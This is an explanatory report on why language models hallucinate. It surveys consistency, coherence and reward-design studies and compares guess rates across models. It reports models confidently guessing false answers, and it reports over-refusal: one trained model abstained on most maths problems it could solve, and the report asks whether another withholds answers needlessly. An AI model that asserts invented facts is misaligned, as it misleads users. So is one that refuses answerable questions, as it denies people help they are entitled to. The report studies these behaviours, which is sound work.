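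A model can check a proof in ways it can't check a birthday. Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones, so the model can look for mistakes and try again, and a proof-checking program such as Lean rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds. With an invented birthday, the model can at most detect that it has no grounds for the date. A finished proof also doesn't show how many false steps the model wrote before it found one that passed the checks.

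## Do inconsistent beliefs and reasoning cause false statements?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but its inconsistency may not be why the dates were false. Researchers can test for stable rationality by repeating or rewording a question to see whether the answer stays the same, asking related questions to see whether the answers fit together, or including the deciding evidence in the question to see whether the answer agrees with it. Of the failures these tests can reveal, disregard for evidence is the most likely to cause hallucination, since answers can vary simply because a model is guessing.

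### Asking the same question again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 recent models answer questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

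The main score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right in 16 attempts, four at each question. If cⱼ of the six answers to question j are right, the score for the family is

R = ∏ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ∏ means multiplying the results for the four questions. The score is harsh. A model that makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores 5/15, or 33%.

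The best five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on this score. Some drop was inevitable, because 16 independent attempts with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% at least once in four tries, so almost all of its few errors were consistent.

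Most of these errors also had little to do with facts. Misread images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and a more relevant 8% came from models solving the familiar version of a puzzle and missing a changed detail, or accepting a false premise. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one model failed. People also made mistakes, with a typical person getting 91% of the original questions right. Three out of four people named a real treaty when the researchers asked about an event that never happened.

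Models can be more consistent than people on matters of opinion. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave consistent answers to reworded questions about values roughly 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time.

Factual answers are less stable, at least in small models. Rewording the question could correct most of the errors that Kim and colleagues studied, but consistency alone would not have corrected them, because the right answer typically came up in only a small share of the wordings. If most of the wrong answers to a question were the same, a model that always gave its most common answer would get that question wrong every time.

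### Answers that should fit together

Suppose a news source is either careful or careless. The probability that its latest report is true should then be

P(true) = P(careful) × P(true | careful) + P(careless) × P(true | careless)

A model might assign a 60% probability to a source being careful, and a 90% probability to the source's report being true if the source is careful, but only 50% if it is careless. Together, these imply a 74% probability that the report is true. If the model gives 85% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

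In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models problems of this kind. The prompt supplied the evidence, such as the source's record on earlier reports, and each question went to the model in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed by an average of less than 2 percentage points from the figure implied by the model's other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial conflicts that persisted across three wordings. More thinking was not associated with fewer conflicts. The two most coherent models used 400–500 tokens of thinking per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400–7,200.

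In every model, larger conflicts tended to accompany larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that this is partly unavoidable, because when two estimates of one probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But estimates that are close together can both be far from the truth. On Potash's scale, Opus 5.5's direct answers were about three times as far from the truth as from its own implied figures. Some of that error was unavoidable, because many problems described the chances only in words such as "usually".

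Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by working out how much money someone could make from it. In one case, a model gave a 40.0% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.3% that it would fall in the next, and 81.7% that it would fall in either. The last figure should have been 78.3%, the sum of the first two. At odds based on these figures, a gambler could make a Dutch book, a set of bets that profits whatever happens, by betting on each separate range and against the combined one.

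Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the money staked, for GPT-OSS-120B, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but differences in general ability could explain both. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain every share would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

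Neither study counted confident false statements, so they show a weakness in stable rationality but do not link it directly to hallucination. Human judgments can be incoherent too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites research in which people judged a possibility more likely after someone listed the separate ways it could happen.

### Two similar scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues looked for errors that models make even though they have the facts they need (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2026). They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and selected pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people and added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one question, the model must decide whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship, was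 a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

The researchers asked each model in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. If a model got both right, they counted it as knowing the deciding facts. They tested four models on 2,925 questions without web search, running each model with less thinking and with more. For DeepSeek, they compared a version that did not think with one that did.

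| Model and thinking | Errors | Errors when it knew both facts | Share of errors with both facts known | Errors with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% | 0% |
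| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% | 0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model got both facts right. Getting both right still helped a great deal, since every model erred more often when it got at least one wrong.

Each check was a single yes-or-no question, so some of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses. If models had often guessed both answers at random, they would have got both wrong about as often as both right. They got both wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors, so guessing both answers explains little. Cases in which a model knew one fact and guessed the other are harder to rule out.

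Supplying both scientists' profiles cut the errors to 3.4% or less, and to zero in six settings. The models could therefore compare two people accurately when given the facts, which suggests the original errors were at least partly failures of recall. The check question includes Einstein's name and is directly about the prize, whereas the main question requires the model to recall that fact while weighing a longer description. Thinking helps models recall stored facts, so its benefit for Claude and DeepSeek fits this explanation. But GPT-5.2 improved only slightly with more thinking, and Gemini did slightly worse.

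### How a common association can win

Hu and colleagues propose that a prompt activates several associations from training, and that a frequent but irrelevant one can outweigh the one that should decide the answer. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because his name appears so often with special relativity in training texts.

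Their mathematical model compares a shortcut answer with the right one:

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (f_s / f_r) × (a_s / a_r)

Here f_s and f_r are how often the shortcut association and the right one appear in training, a_s and a_r are the probabilities that each association leads to its own answer, and ≳ means "at least roughly". If the shortcut is ten times as common and both associations are equally likely to lead to their answers, the shortcut answer is about ten times as probable as the right one.

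The derivation assumes that once the prompt has activated the two associations, the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between them. This nearly assumes that the model ignores the evidence, which is the behaviour the derivation is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues also give a looser version, in which the evidence can shift the balance by a limited amount but a common enough shortcut still wins.

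A simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 with more thinking, for instance, got 8.2% of those questions wrong and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific associations, such as one between a person and an award. Failed recall would also fit these results, because a model can rule out a famous person more easily if it remembers more about that person. In all eight settings, models that missed one of the two facts did worse when the missed fact was the one that ruled out the wrong candidate.

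### Walking to the car wash

The same theory could explain a well-known mistake, which *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces to a post on the social network Mastodon. The user had told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said he should walk, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to salience bias, meaning that the stated distance affects the answer more than the unstated need to bring the car.

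*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this by changing the distance and the goal separately. Six of seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the original question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal, which is why the car has to go, had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

The researchers then varied the distance for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve for both. Making the destination a car wash shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, although it should have made distance irrelevant. This is better evidence for a competing association than the scientist questions provide, because the researchers varied the suspected cause. The experiment does not show that the association was strong because it was common in the training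 text.

A model that makes this error may still be able to work out the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials when its prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a real product, it chose driving in none of 20 trials. These tests date from early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

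Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which a tempting answer conflicts with something in the prompt. In one, an inspector is waiting to test the brake battery on a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. A model chose walking. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for the non-thinking version of DeepSeek. Some questions are debatable, such as whether to speak to a lighting operator or send a message during a live show. But missing facts cannot explain an error like the trailer one, because the user told the model that the inspector needed to test the trailer's battery.

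Hu and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence is behavioural. They could not examine the models' training text or see which associations were active, so they cannot show that frequency caused the errors. Gemini's low error rate on the scientist questions may partly reflect its role in writing them. Hu and colleagues also exclude failures to abstain and answers that a model invents because it lacks a fact. Each question offered two options and no "I don't know", so the results do little to explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday.

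### When consistent answers are false

Varying answers can be useful as a warning. Farquhar and colleagues developed a measure called semantic entropy that detects when a model's answers vary in meaning. Software asks the same question about ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The measure is then

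H = −∑ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of probability in group i, which one can estimate by counting answers. If every answer means the same thing, H is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would form three equal groups, giving H = log 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at identifying wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance. A measure that looked only at the wording scored 0.69. Semantic entropy can still make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers.

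Semantic entropy cannot detect a false answer that a model gives every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. In four small models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, often no better than chance.

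Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Varying errors became much less common as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Consistency therefore improved partly because a larger share of the remaining errors were self-consistent, much as with GPT-6.2 Astra. Popular misconceptions probably do not account for most self-consistent errors, because different models rarely shared them. Llama 3.1 70B shared less than 10% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors.

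Errors on the scientist questions are just as hard to detect. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored only 0.53. A method that checked the answers against both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99, but it had access to the facts that settled each question.

Models can give false answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that small open models answered correctly in six attempts out of six. When the researchers put each question after some unrelated text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, the models got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of those false answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The same high-certainty errors recurred under a second prompt more often than expected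 by chance.

These models gave inconsistent answers across prompts but were certain of each answer. Repeating the altered prompt would often have produced the same false answer, while asking the question plainly would have exposed the conflict. However, the second prompt describes a weaker student called Bob who only needs to pass a test, and it says that guessing is better than leaving a blank. Some errors may have come from the model playing Bob or following that advice. This cannot explain every case, because the child's request has no such instruction.

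### Cause or symptom?

A model that gives different answers to the same question is often guessing. Lowering the temperature would remove most contradictions between its answers, but it would not teach the model Kalai's birthday or make it more likely to express uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues used this symptom by having models abstain when two answers to a question differed. The check kept many of the models' guesses from reaching the user, though it did not make the guesses more consistent.

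Faulty reasoning can cause a false statement when a model disregards evidence. The question about the trailer contains the evidence the model needs to answer correctly, so "I don't know" would be a poor answer. The scientist questions are an intermediate case, because the model has to recall some of the evidence from memory.

Researchers could test more directly whether inconsistency causes false statements or is only a symptom by training several copies of one model. One copy would earn a reward whenever its answers to reworded and related questions agreed, whether or not they were true. Another would learn to express doubt whenever its own sampled answers differed, with no reward for making them agree. A control copy would receive the same amount of training with randomly assigned rewards. The copy trained for consistency could earn its reward by answering "I don't know" to everything,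 so the researchers would have to hold its abstention rate steady.

The test would include facts absent from the training text, facts the model recalls only when a question is worded in certain ways, and problems that include the evidence needed to answer them. The researchers would count correct answers, confident false answers and abstentions separately for each group. If inconsistency causes false statements, the copy trained for consistency should replace some of its false answers with true ones. If inconsistency is only a symptom, that copy should repeat the same false answers. In that case, the copy trained to express doubt should make fewer confident false statements, even if its underlying guesses vary as much as before.

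The result could easily differ between groups. Making a model's answers consistent with each other can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. But if a model had to reconcile its advice to walk to the car wash with its own answer about where the car needs to be, it might start recommending that people drive.

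## Why equally capable models guess at very different rates

If language models make things up because they lack general abilities such as reasoning and planning, they should guess less as they become more capable. If they instead guess because training and grading reward it, their guess rates should depend on how developers trained them, and two equally capable models could differ widely.

Leading models differ widely. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a false answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

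### A test that invites models to abstain

All four figures come from a test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heat content of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton.

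Models answer without web search or other tools. The instructions ask for the answer alone and say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades the replies. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance counts as an abstention even if it goes on to suggest possible answers. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, then

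guess rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a 59% guess rate gives about 24 false answers to the other 40 questions, while the one with a 4% guess rate gives fewer than two. Both might guess more often in ordinary use, because the test instructions encourage models to abstain.

A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

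In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. It dropped questions that were public or had become too easy, revised others and added new ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 4 Argon's guess rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's was nearly the same on both (51% and 50%), so only results from the same version are comparable.

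### Knowledge and guessing in the latest models

The table shows results on the new version. The company publishes only some of these figures for each model, and the rest are estimates from the two formulas. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a live leaderboard.

| Model | Correct | False | Partly correct or unanswered | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
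| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

The most accurate model, Fable 5.2, had one of the higher guess rates. GPT-6.2 Astra, the second most accurate, had a guess rate of 59%.

Overall capability didn't predict guessing either. On the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge, Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59, with GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead of both. Not guessing counts for 5% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology. This gives Carbon an advantage of only about 2 points over Opus 5.5, so the two models would still be close without it.

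Some very small models guess rarely. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion weights, had a guess rate of 8%, the third lowest on the leaderboard. On the leaderboard's old version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models had more knowledge but did not consistently guess less. Kalai and colleagues suggest that having less knowledge can make abstaining easier, because a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to judge its confidence each time.

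Their OpenAI summary from September 2025 also compares two models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA.

| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| False | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Guess rate | 33% | 99% |

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini. It got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If the two models knew about the same amount, nearly all of those extra answers were wrong guesses.

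### Changes from one model to the next

Guess rates have also changed sharply between successive models from the same company. These results are from the old version of AA-Omniscience, and the share of false answers can again be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23% |
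| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |

*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports the 88% guessing rate for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports the 38-point fall that followed. Accuracy barely changed between those two models, so extra knowledge cannot explain why false answers fell by about 16 per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that guessing fell again in the next model, while accuracy fell by 5 points. At OpenAI, accuracy rose by 4 points as guessing fell, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

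The missing-abilities view could explain the improvement in these newer models, since they were also more capable than the ones they replaced, but guess rates have not fallen steadily as capability has grown. GPT-5 had a guess rate of 81% in 2025, while its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%. On the new version of the test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

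More thinking did not reliably reduce guessing either. Gemini 4 Carbon had a guess rate of 4% at medium thinking effort and 11% at high effort. For Fable 5.2, the published scores imply a rate of 57–59% at each of its three highest effort settings.

### What these comparisons cannot show

A model's guess rate can rise because it knows more. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 answers 12 falsely and leaves nine unanswered or only partly answered, so its guess rate is 12 out of 21 missed questions, or 57%. If it learned the answer to one of those nine, it would still give 12 false answers, but its guess rate would rise to 12 out of 20, or 60%.

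This problem has less effect on the share of a model's answers that are false. Leaving out partly correct answers, that share was about 13% for Fable 5.2, 21% for Opus 5.5, 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The models differ less on this measure than in guess rate, but they still differ. Differences in knowledge also cannot explain the 2025 results for Grok 4 and GPT-5, which both answered 39% of questions correctly but had guess rates of 64% and 81%.

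Which model is most useful depends on how much harm a false answer does. If one false answer cancels out one correct answer, Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67 to Carbon's 54 and Argon's 46. If it cancels out three, the models score about the same. If it cancels out nine, as it might in medicine, Argon scores highest at about 30, and Fable 5.2 falls to about −30.

The cause is hard to isolate, mainly because the models differ in training text, size, architecture and post-training all at once. For example, Google did not disclose its training methods for Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change in rewards made its successor more cautious. The results show that capability alone does not determine how much a model guesses. They fit the incentive explanation but don't confirm it, because nobody outside the companies knows which incentives each model was trained under.

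### Training copies of one model with different rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with different rewards, an experiment that comparisons between companies cannot replace. Under one reward, a copy gained a point for a correct answer and lost a point for anything else, including "I don't know". Under the other, "I don't know" scored zero.

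During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training method compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose a group contains only one false answer and one abstention. The first reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. Under the second reward, the average is −0.5, and the abstention has an advantage of +1 while the false answer has −1. An abstention scores above the average under this reward whenever the group has more false answers than correct ones, so the model is encouraged to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

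The researchers trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets, including held-out questions from the first. The table gives averages for models answering without documents. Its last two rows show models trained to imitate sample answers instead.

| Training | Llama correct | Llama false | Qwen correct | Qwen false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
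| Reward: abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Reward: abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for questions the model always missed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |

When abstention scored the same as a false answer, both models almost stopped abstaining. When abstention scored zero, Llama gave about two-thirds fewer false answers and Qwen about four-fifths fewer. Correct answers also fell, by 5.7 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. Llama thus lost one correct answer for every seven or eight false ones it avoided, and Qwen lost one for every six.

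The loss was smaller when compared with the untrained models, at 1.1 and 4.1 points. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the copy of Llama trained with a score of zero for abstaining gave more correct answers than the untrained one (44.4% versus 37.7%) and far fewer false ones (18.8% versus 54.1%).

This is strong evidence that rewards can cause or prevent guessing, because the copies started from the same weights and practised on the same questions. The models also seem to have had usable information about what they knew, since otherwise they could not have dropped so many false answers while keeping most of the correct ones. But the experiment used small models and cannot show which rewards made GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 guess.

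Even with a better reward, the improved Llama still misjudged when to answer. On questions that require combining several facts, it answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% incorrectly without documents. Under that reward, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also keep answering but say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a numerical confidence after their reasoning. They combined the usual point for a correct answer with the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities:

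reward = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, and s is the stated confidence. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, s, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that gives a false birthday with complete confidence loses one point, but it would lose only 0.0004 if it gave the same date with 2% confidence.

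Damani and colleagues report that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards tend to worsen calibration and increase false answers. Their alternative reward substantially improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. The benefit comes mainly from the warning the model attaches to an answer.

### Teaching models answers they do not know

Training Llama to imitate correct answers made it less truthful in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. False answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and correct ones fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. The researchers think that training a model to give answers it does not know encourages it to go beyond its knowledge.

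Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trained a model on question-and-answer pairs and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Stopping the training early or replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" avoided much of the harm.

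These results once seemed to show that training on unfamiliar facts teaches models to guess. The later experiments by Kaplan and colleagues suggest that forgetting is also a cause, so this training may produce false answers both by making models less likely to abstain and by disrupting what they already know.

### The cost of refusing too often

Rewarding abstention too heavily makes a model withhold correct answers. Wei and colleagues tried three abstention rewards on Llama, using one set of questions with documents supplied. In each case a correct answer gained a point and a false one lost a point, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the reward.

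| Reward for abstaining | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 false answers and about one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising it again removed only 3.6 more false answers, along with six correct ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a false answer does considerably more harm than a correct one does good.

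Imitation can make a model refuse many more questions that it could have answered. Wei and colleagues trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly in all of 256 attempts. On a test of school mathematics, a model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, although it had solved 83.0% before this training. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it. The model trained with a zero score for abstention solved 84.6% of the problems on the same test and abstained on 2.7%.

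Gemini 4 Argon's low guess rate might also be partly due to needless refusals. On the old test, it gave about 15 fewer false answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also 5 fewer correct ones. If Argon knew at least as much as the older model, it withheld some answers it could have got right, but it might equally have known less about those topics. Researchers could find out by requiring Argon to answer the questions it declined and counting how many it got right. Frequent successes would suggest it was too cautious, whereas a success rate of a few percent would mean it was right to abstain.

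### A reply from the missing-abilities view

A defender of the missing-abilities view could object that a high score on the Intelligence Index does not show that a model has the abilities LeCun named. A model can write software and solve physics problems without persistent memory or a world model learned from video. If all current models lack these abilities, high guess rates among the most capable ones are unsurprising.

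That reply explains why capable models still guess, but not why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses nearly fifteen times as often as Gemini 4 Argon. An ability that all the models lack cannot explain why they differ. The defender would need to name an ability that Argon and the tiny LFM3-1.7B have and GPT-6.2 Astra does not. Wei and colleagues' experiment is even harder to reconcile with LeCun's list, because changing the reward cut Llama's guess rate from 100% to about 30% without giving it a persistent memory or a planning system.

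One could say that the training gave Llama a new ability, recognising when to abstain. This makes the missing-abilities view easier to defend, but the misjudgement view emphasises this same ability, and incentives determine whether a model learns to use it.

The missing-abilities view is more plausible as an explanation of the gaps in what models know. Argon did not give a fully correct answer to about half of the questions, and being cautious did not give it the missing facts. A model that says it does not know Adam Kalai's birthday avoids a false statement, but the user still doesn't have the date.
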